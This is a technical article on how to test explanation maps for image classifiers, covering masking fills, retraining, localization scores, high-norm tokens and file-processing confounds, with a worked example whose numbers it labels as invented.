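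Suppose a simple dog classifier looks for light fur and a dark nose. Its score is 4F − 5N, where F and N are the brightness of the two areas, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In one photograph, F is 0.8 and N is 0.1, so the score is 2.7. Map A ranks the fur first and map B ranks the nose first. A deletion test covers the top-ranked area and looks for the lower score:

| Fill | Score after covering the fur (map A) | Score after covering the nose (map B) | Better map |
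|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.5 | 3.2 | A |
| Mid-grey | 1.5 | 0.7 | B |
| White | 3.5 | −1.8 | B |

The maps get the same score once both areas are covered, so the first step decides the ranking. Painting the nose black makes it look even more like a dog's nose, and painting the fur white makes it look even more like a dog's fur. Each row correctly shows which area matters more, but compared with a different color (black, grey or white).

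*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for linear models. When the deletion test replaces pixels with zero, methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel value, such as integrated gradients, score best. Gradient saliency and SmoothGrad score best if the test adds random noise to the pixels instead.

The team then scored more than 15 explanation methods for a ResNet-50 on over 2,000 ImageNet images. The deletion ranking changed considerably with the fill. The insertion ranking was more stable. Worryingly, this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still very unlike ordinary photographs, so the test mostly measured how quickly a map made a strange image recognisable.

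Picard and colleagues found that none of the common fills for masked pixels removed information while keeping the image familiar to the network. When given images made entirely of fill, the network still confidently predicted a class for most of the fills. They propose instead filling with an image optimised so that the features just before the network's output are close to zero. This improves the trade-off, but the image has to be made separately for each model.

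A method can also optimise the test score directly. Møller and colleagues trained a network to produce maps that score well on insertion and deletion, and it generally outscored existing methods. They report that its maps also pass the weight test. But a high score is weaker evidence that a method's maps are right when the method was trained on that score. A stricter check would replace the masked pixels with a fill not used in training.

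### Covered patches as unusual inputs

A photograph with black squares is unlike almost anything in ImageNet, and a network may respond to the squares themselves. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches in ImageNet photographs and gave the altered photographs to a ResNet-50. Its predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new labels had little to do with the picture. Other fill colours gave similar results. Blurring the patches caused less bias, but a blurred patch still shows some of what it is meant to hide.

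This bias affects explanation methods that use masking as well as the tests that evaluate them. LIME, for example, hides many random combinations of patches and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet with eight fill colours, and the highest-ranked patches overlapped between colours only slightly more than randomly chosen patches would.

They then covered the top patches from four LIME-style maps and counted how often the ResNet's label changed. One map came from the ResNet itself, one from a separately trained ResNet, one from a transformer, and one was random. The label changed at about the same rate for all four, so in this setting a deletion test could not distinguish a network's own explanation from a random one.

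Transformers offer an alternative because attention works with any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues dropped the hidden patches' tokens before the first attention layer and kept the position embeddings of the rest. The small transformer they tested usually kept its original label or chose a related one. Dropping the patches ranked highest by its own LIME map now changed its label fastest, and dropping those ranked highest by the random map had much less effect.

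Dropping tokens is probably the best way to mask inputs to a plain vision transformer, but it can remove only whole patches, and the position embeddings of the remaining tokens still indicate where the gaps are. In a model that uses high-norm tokens, dropping plain background patches might remove tokens the model needs for internal computation, so a lower score wouldn't prove that the background's content mattered. Some of the improvement comes from the architecture, because the transformer handled black patches much better than the ResNet did.

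### Retraining after removal

Another option for convolutional networks is to train them on masked images so that such images are familiar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". In every training and test image, ROAR replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with the average colour. It then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the method's map is good, the replacement should remove useful information and make the new network less accurate.

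Masking tests give very different results when networks are retrained on the masked images. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs scored 76.7% on intact photographs but 0.5% on the altered ones, while networks trained on altered photographs scored 63.5% on them. Most of the first network's loss of accuracy therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than missing information.

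They also tested the method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were useful. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as they removed those features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

On real photographs, gradient saliency, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing random pixels and no better than an edge detector. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients did much better than random.

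Maps may score worse than random because the removed pixels form a visible pattern. If a map marks the outline of every bird, filling those pixels with a flat colour leaves the outline visible, and the new network can learn to use it. Random removal doesn't create this pattern, so a worse-than-random score doesn't necessarily mean that the maps pick out less useful pixels than random selection does.

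ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own, more detailed method, but the difference nearly disappeared when the researchers smoothed their map. Removing a whole region destroys information that a network could otherwise recover from neighbouring pixels.

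ROAR's most basic limitation is that it tests a new network, which may use different cues. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a watermark, and a correct map highlights it. With the watermark removed, a new network can learn to recognise the horses themselves, so its accuracy barely falls and the correct map scores poorly. ROAR is therefore better at measuring how much useful information a set of pixels contains than at checking what a particular model used.

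Researchers still use the test widely. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) lists more than a dozen studies that use or extend it, and notes that the choice of metric is still disputed. Jain and colleagues propose a compromise that needs less computation. They train one network on images with half of the patches removed at random and use it for every map. This made LIME maps for a ResNet distinguishable from random ones, but the maps explain a modified network instead of the original.

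### What localization scores measure

Localization scores compare a heatmap with an outline or box that a person drew around the object. They need no masking or retraining, but they measure whether the map highlights the area a person considers important, which may not be the area the model used.

For example, the aeroplane classifier relied partly on border fill. On a photograph where the borders mattered most, a correct map would highlight them and lose points for missing the plane. An edge detector or a blob in the middle of the image could score higher, even though neither contains any information about the classifier.

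Cedro and Chlebus used such scores to test whether larger models have better explanations. They compared 11 models, including ResNets, DenseNets (another type of convolutional network) and vision transformers, with five explanation methods on three datasets. Their main measure, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of the highest-valued heatmap pixels that fall inside the human outline, where the number of heatmap pixels considered equals the number of pixels in the outline.

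The largest model in a family scored best in only 11 of 90 comparisons, or 12%, and 48 comparisons showed no significant difference. This is good evidence against assuming that a larger model will produce better-localised heatmaps. It is weaker evidence about whether the heatmaps explain the models correctly, partly because many scores were close to what chance would give. A map of random noise should score about the same as the share of the image inside the outline:

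| Dataset | Average share inside the outline | Gradient saliency, range over models | Grad-CAM, range over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 29.7% | 32.0–36.7% | 31.3–45.8% |
| X-rays for COVID-19 | 18.1% | 24.7–29.6% | 19.5–34.9% |
| X-rays for collapsed lung | 1.4% | 1.4–3.3% | 0.9–2.4% |

A second measure in the study has a similar problem. It averages the share of positive importance inside the outline and the share of negative importance outside it. Grad-CAM has no negative values, so it can't score above 0.5. Cedro and Chlebus give the measure's baseline as zero, but a Grad-CAM map spread evenly over a pet photograph would score about 0.15, half the fraction of the photograph that the outline covers. The two transformers scored barely higher, at 0.155 and 0.158.

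The collapsed-lung results are the most striking because the models detected the condition fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.87. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may have relied on cues outside the marked area. This is plausible, since a model could detect the tube that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, and a correct map would then highlight the tube.

But the low scores don't establish this. The average outline covers only 709 pixels, fewer than the 1,024 pixels in one cell of a ResNet's final 7 × 7 grid, so even a well-placed Grad-CAM highlight would mostly fall outside it. Gradient saliency has finer resolution, but its noise can scatter the highest values. Comparing the effects of covering the outlined area and an equally large area elsewhere would give more direct evidence, provided the models could handle the masks.

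Localization scores are more informative when the task limits what the model can use. In Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs, only the espresso determined the label, so a faithful map of a correct prediction should favour it. But the network was right only about 77% of the time, and when it was wrong, a faithful map might highlight the baboon.

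## Controls for a claim about a vision model

To check a claim about a particular model, a researcher has to work out which artifacts could have produced the evidence and test for each of them. General tests of a heatmap method can't settle whether such a claim is true. The procedure below checks an invented claim, using invented numbers.

A team studies a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches and no registers. Its photographs are 1,400 × 1,000 pixels. Preprocessing shrinks them to 224 × 160 and adds 32 rows of grey border fill above and below, which gives a grid of 196 patches. On 200 photographs of boats, the average probability of "boat" is 0.90, and the CLS token's attention to the patches in the last layer looks like this:

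| | Sky | Boat | Water | Border fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patches | 56 | 14 | 70 | 56 |
| Share of patch attention | 60% | 15% | 20% | 5% |

The team concludes that the classifier recognises boats by attending to the sky. Eight controls could challenge this:

| Control | Artifact it targets | Result that counts against the claim | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contentless input | Position signals, padding | The sky's usual positions get as much attention without a photograph | A few runs |
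| Shift and flip | Patterns fixed to the frame | The highlight doesn't move with the sky | About ten runs per image |
| Resolution and interpolation sweep | Resizing and enlargement | The highlight appears only at some settings | Nine runs per image, slower at large sizes |
| Change of padding or border fill | Border effects | A new border changes the sky's share or the boat score | A few runs, or retraining |
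| Matched processing | Compression and size cues | Other photographs become "boats" when saved like the boat photographs | Re-saving the test set, perhaps retraining |
| Histogram of token norms | High-norm tokens | A few unusual tokens hold most of the sky's attention | One run per image, with access to activations |
| Attention totals | Weights left out of the map | Patches get little of the total attention | Same run as the histogram |
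| Intervention | Any suspected cause | The score stays the same without the sky | Days of work |

### Blank, shifted and resized images

For the *contentless input*, the team runs plain grey, black and white images through the whole pipeline, much like the zero-input experiments on padding and position. They avoid blue because the model might process it as sky. In the boat photographs, the sky fills four rows of patches, or 29% of the grid. On the blank images, those rows get 31% of the patch attention, so position explains little of the 60%. If they had got 58%, the map would mostly reflect position in the frame.

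The *shift-and-flip test* shifts or flips the photograph, computes a new map, and then reverses the change on that map so that it lines up with the original. The border fill leaves room to move each boat photograph up or down by one or two whole patches without cropping it. Five vertical positions, each with and without a horizontal flip, give ten versions of each photograph.

*Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* uses the same operations to clean up features, averaging them over shifted and flipped copies of the image. The average over ten copies came close to the average over 200, and the process took less than 200 milliseconds. The paper also reports that artifacts mostly stay in the same place in DINOv2 but not in CLIP, so moving the image can either leave an artifact where it was or make it appear somewhere new.

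Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turn the comparison into a score. For n transformations g of an image x, it is

E = (1/n) Σ cos(map(g(x)), g(map(x)))

A map that moves exactly with the image scores 1, but so does a uniform map, and a very blurry one comes close. The score therefore needs a baseline, such as the similarity between maps of different photographs.

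A low consistency score can come from the explanation method rather than an artifact in the model. Crabbé and van der Schaar built classifiers whose output stayed exactly the same when an image shifted and wrapped around at the edges. One explanation method still gave different maps because it compared each image with random reference images. A reference that looks the same after the shift, such as a uniform colour, avoids this. They also found that maps could become much less consistent when a network's output was only slightly sensitive to shifts.

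In the boat example, the sky receives between 57% and 61% of the patch attention in all ten versions, so the claim passes. But when the team lines up the maps, only about one of the four brightest patches is still over the same piece of sky. A narrower claim, such as that the model attends to a particular cloud, would fail.

For the *resolution and interpolation sweep*, the team runs the model at 224, 336 and 448 pixels, using three resizing methods. It also draws each map with nearest-neighbour enlargement, to check that no highlight comes from smoothing. The sky's share of attention stays between 55% and 63%. If it had been 60% at one setting and 25% at the others, the team could make the claim only for that setting.

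Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested a detector that passes an image through an autoencoder and measures how much it changes, since generated images tend to change less. For images from the generator BigGAN, the AUROC was 0.911 when the shorter side was resized to 512 pixels, but only 0.528 at the original size. The effect reversed for Midjourney, with an AUROC of 0.834 after resizing and 0.989 at the original size. BigGAN's images are small, so the detector may have been responding partly to the enlargement. Each figure rests on only 100 generated images, but the BigGAN gap is too large to be due to chance.

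The strength of the perturbation in a test can matter just as much. Zhou and Wang also tested a detector that adds noise to an image and assumes that the features of real photographs will change less. With weak noise, its AUROC for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 0.534, barely better than chance. With strong noise it was 0.149, which means that the features of real photographs usually changed more. An experimenter who tried only one noise level could have drawn either conclusion.

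For the *change of padding* in a convolutional network, a researcher replaces zero padding with reflect or symmetric padding and recomputes the map. If the result changes, retraining with the new padding shows whether the zeros or just an unfamiliar border caused the change. The boat classifier has no padded convolutions, so the team changes the border fill from grey to black and then to a mirror image of the photograph. The boat probability stays within 0.01 of its original value. If the new fills had raised the boat scores of photographs without boats, that would have suggested a shortcut like the one in the aeroplane classifier.

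### Matching file settings across classes

The team finds that its boat photographs came from a website that saves JPEGs at quality 75, while most of its other photographs were saved at quality 95. Compression leaves visible traces in smooth areas, so a model that detects compression might well rely on the sky. To test this, the team re-saves the photographs without boats at quality 75. The share that the model labels "boat" rises from 2.0% to 2.4%, so compression is at most a weak cue. A rise to 20% would have meant that the sky mattered partly because of its compression traces.

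In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found a much stronger effect in detectors of AI-generated images. The detectors were trained on GenImage, which contains real photographs saved as JPEGs and generated images saved without loss. When the researchers compressed the generated images, the detectors classified many of them as real. Compression might have caused this by destroying genuine traces of the generator, so the researchers also compressed real photographs of faces, which have no such traces and had been stored without loss. One detector's accuracy on these photographs rose from 80.45% to 94.84% at JPEG quality 95 and to 100% at quality 60, so compression itself made the detector more likely to classify an image as real.

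They then trained new detectors on real and generated images with the same JPEG quality, similar sizes and the same mix of subjects. A ResNet-50's average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, although the training set was less than a quarter as large. But accuracy fell by about 7 points when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on Wukong, a generator with the same output size, probably because the size cue had raised the original score.

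Re-saving every file at the same JPEG quality is easier, but it doesn't fully match the images. Grommelt and colleagues point out that compressing a JPEG again changes it further, so a photograph compressed twice still differs from a generated image compressed once. They avoided this by choosing real photographs already saved at quality 96 and compressing the generated images once at that setting. Zhou and Wang instead re-saved everything at quality 95. This barely changed their scores on otherwise unaltered images, but it halved the suspicious improvement in detection that heavy compression seemed to cause.

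For a claim about embeddings, the "pos-same" and "neg-same" arrangements in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* serve the same purpose.

### Token norms and attention totals

The team next plots the norms of all patch tokens at the input to the last layer, whose attention the map shows. Most norms are between 30 and 60, but each photograph has about four patches with norms near 200, all in the sky. These four get 48% of the patch attention. The other 52 sky patches share 12%, or 0.23% each, while the boat's patches get 1.07% each. Excluding those four patches, the model attends more than four times as strongly to a boat patch as to a sky patch.

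Both the high and low ends of the norm histogram need checking. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* found that artifact tokens had unusually high norms in DINOv2, but mostly had lower norms than their neighbours in CLIP and OpenCLIP. However, Jiang and colleagues found high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP, so the result may depend on the layer and on which tokens count as artifacts. If the histogram had shown a single group of similar norms, this objection to the sky claim would not have applied, though bright patches can also have ordinary norms.

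The map also leaves out the attention that the CLS token gives to itself and to any registers. With m registers and patches k pixels wide, an input of H × W pixels gives m + 1 + HW/k² tokens that share the attention. The boat classifier has 197 tokens, and its CLS token gives half of its attention to itself. The sky's 60% of the map is therefore 30% of the total attention, with 24 percentage points going to the four high-norm patches and 6 to the rest of the sky. If the patches together had received 5% of the total, the map would have provided very little information about the output, whatever it highlighted.

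### Changing the suspected cause

The results so far suggest that high-norm tokens make the sky look important. The team tests this by moving the activations that create these tokens to an added token, as Jiang and colleagues did. The four bright spots disappear, the sky's share of patch attention falls from 60% to 24%, and the boat probability stays at 0.90. The spots therefore had little to do with what the patches under them showed.

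This doesn't rule out that the model uses the sky, because information from the sky could reach the CLS token through other patches or earlier layers. The team therefore edits the photographs:

| Edit | Average boat probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Sky replaced with sky from another boat photograph | 0.89 |
| Sky replaced with a plain indoor wall | 0.86 |
| Water replaced with water from another boat photograph | 0.89 |
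| Water replaced with sand | 0.55 |
| Boat replaced with water | 0.30 |

Replacing sky with sky, or water with water, shows how much the cutting and pasting itself lowers the average probability. Removing the sky lowers it by a further 0.03, and removing the water lowers it by a further 0.34. The whole effect of the sky comes from the 40 photographs with the smallest boats, where the probability falls by 0.15. The team should conclude that the classifier relies mainly on the boat and the water, and uses the sky a little when the boat is small. If the indoor wall had lowered the average to 0.40, the original claim would have been largely right, even though the attention map was poor evidence for it.

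Lapuschkin and colleagues found a real classifier that relied on water to recognise boats. The classifier was an older type of model that summarises local image patterns, and its heatmaps for "boat" were brightest over the water at the bottom of the picture. Boats that blocked the water could count as evidence against the label. The model predicted "aeroplane" for a shipwreck on land, while a neural network still used the outline of the wreck as evidence for a boat. Their average precision on boats, 70.9% for the older model and 77.2% for the network, does not show how differently they worked.

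### Why one control is not enough

The sky claim passed the first five controls but was still mostly wrong. High-norm tokens tend to form in plain areas, so they can follow the sky as it moves and reappear at every resolution. The team needed the histogram to find these tokens and explain why the map was so bright over the sky, and the edited photographs to test whether the model used the sky.

Each control can also introduce its own problems. A shifted image has a new border, a blank image is unfamiliar to the model, and a pasted sky has edges that the original lacked. An explanation is more convincing when it holds under several controls that don't share a weakness.

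Removing an artifact can also remove something the model needs. OpenCLIP lost accuracy when Jiang and colleagues switched off the neurons that produce its high-norm tokens, but not when they moved those neurons' activations to an added token. Removing position signals can remove a useful cue for locating the sky.

It helps to replace a suspected cause instead of deleting it, and to add it to images that lack it. Cutting a watermark out of a horse photograph could damage the image in other ways, but such damage can't explain why adding the watermark to a photograph of a car made the model classify the car as a horse.

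### What toolkits and reporting proposals cover

Few of these controls are available in existing software, which mostly tests explanation methods. Ecosyste.ms' *quantus*, a catalogue page for the toolkit Quantus, lists more than 35 metrics, including randomization, masking and localization tests. The closest to the shift-and-flip test is "Continuity", which compares an image's maps before and after the image is changed. "Input Invariance" adds a constant to the pixel values and doesn't move the image. None of the listed metrics measures token norms, attention to the CLS token and registers, or differences in file processing between classes. The toolkit's developers warn that a metric may not measure what its inventors intended.

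*XAI-Units* (2025) tests explanation methods in controlled settings, so that a bad score can be attributed to the method instead of the model. These tests can show whether a method is fit to use, but not whether a particular classifier's boat predictions depend on the sky. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists several other toolkits that compute explanations, such as Captum and Xplique, and concludes that no single metric or method meets every requirement.

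*Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard summary, called a saliency card, for each explanation method. A card covers ten attributes, including how much the method depends on its settings, how it responds to changes in the input, and whether its maps contain misleading visual patterns. The reference image in integrated gradients is one such setting. It is often black, in which case the method gives black pixels no importance, even where they mark a fracture in an X-ray.

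The cards would prompt a researcher to look for some of these artifacts, but they describe a method and not a particular study. Two papers could use the same card with different crops, input sizes and file formats. Zhou and Wang come closer to what is missing, since they ask papers on image detectors to report the network, resizing and cropping as experimental variables. For claims about vision models in general, every paper should report:

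- **Files:** the format, compression quality and image size for each class.
- **Preprocessing:** the software version, resizing method, crop, border fill and normalisation, in the order applied.
- **Model:** the exact weights, padding or patch size, number of registers, and any interpolation of position embeddings.
- **Input size:** the size used for the accuracy figures and the size used for the maps.
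- **Map:** the method, layer, heads and reference image, and the share of attention that goes to tokens outside the map.
- **Drawing:** the treatment of negative values, the scaling and clipping, and the enlargement method.
- **Tests:** the fill used for masked areas, the strengths tried, and how the example images were chosen.
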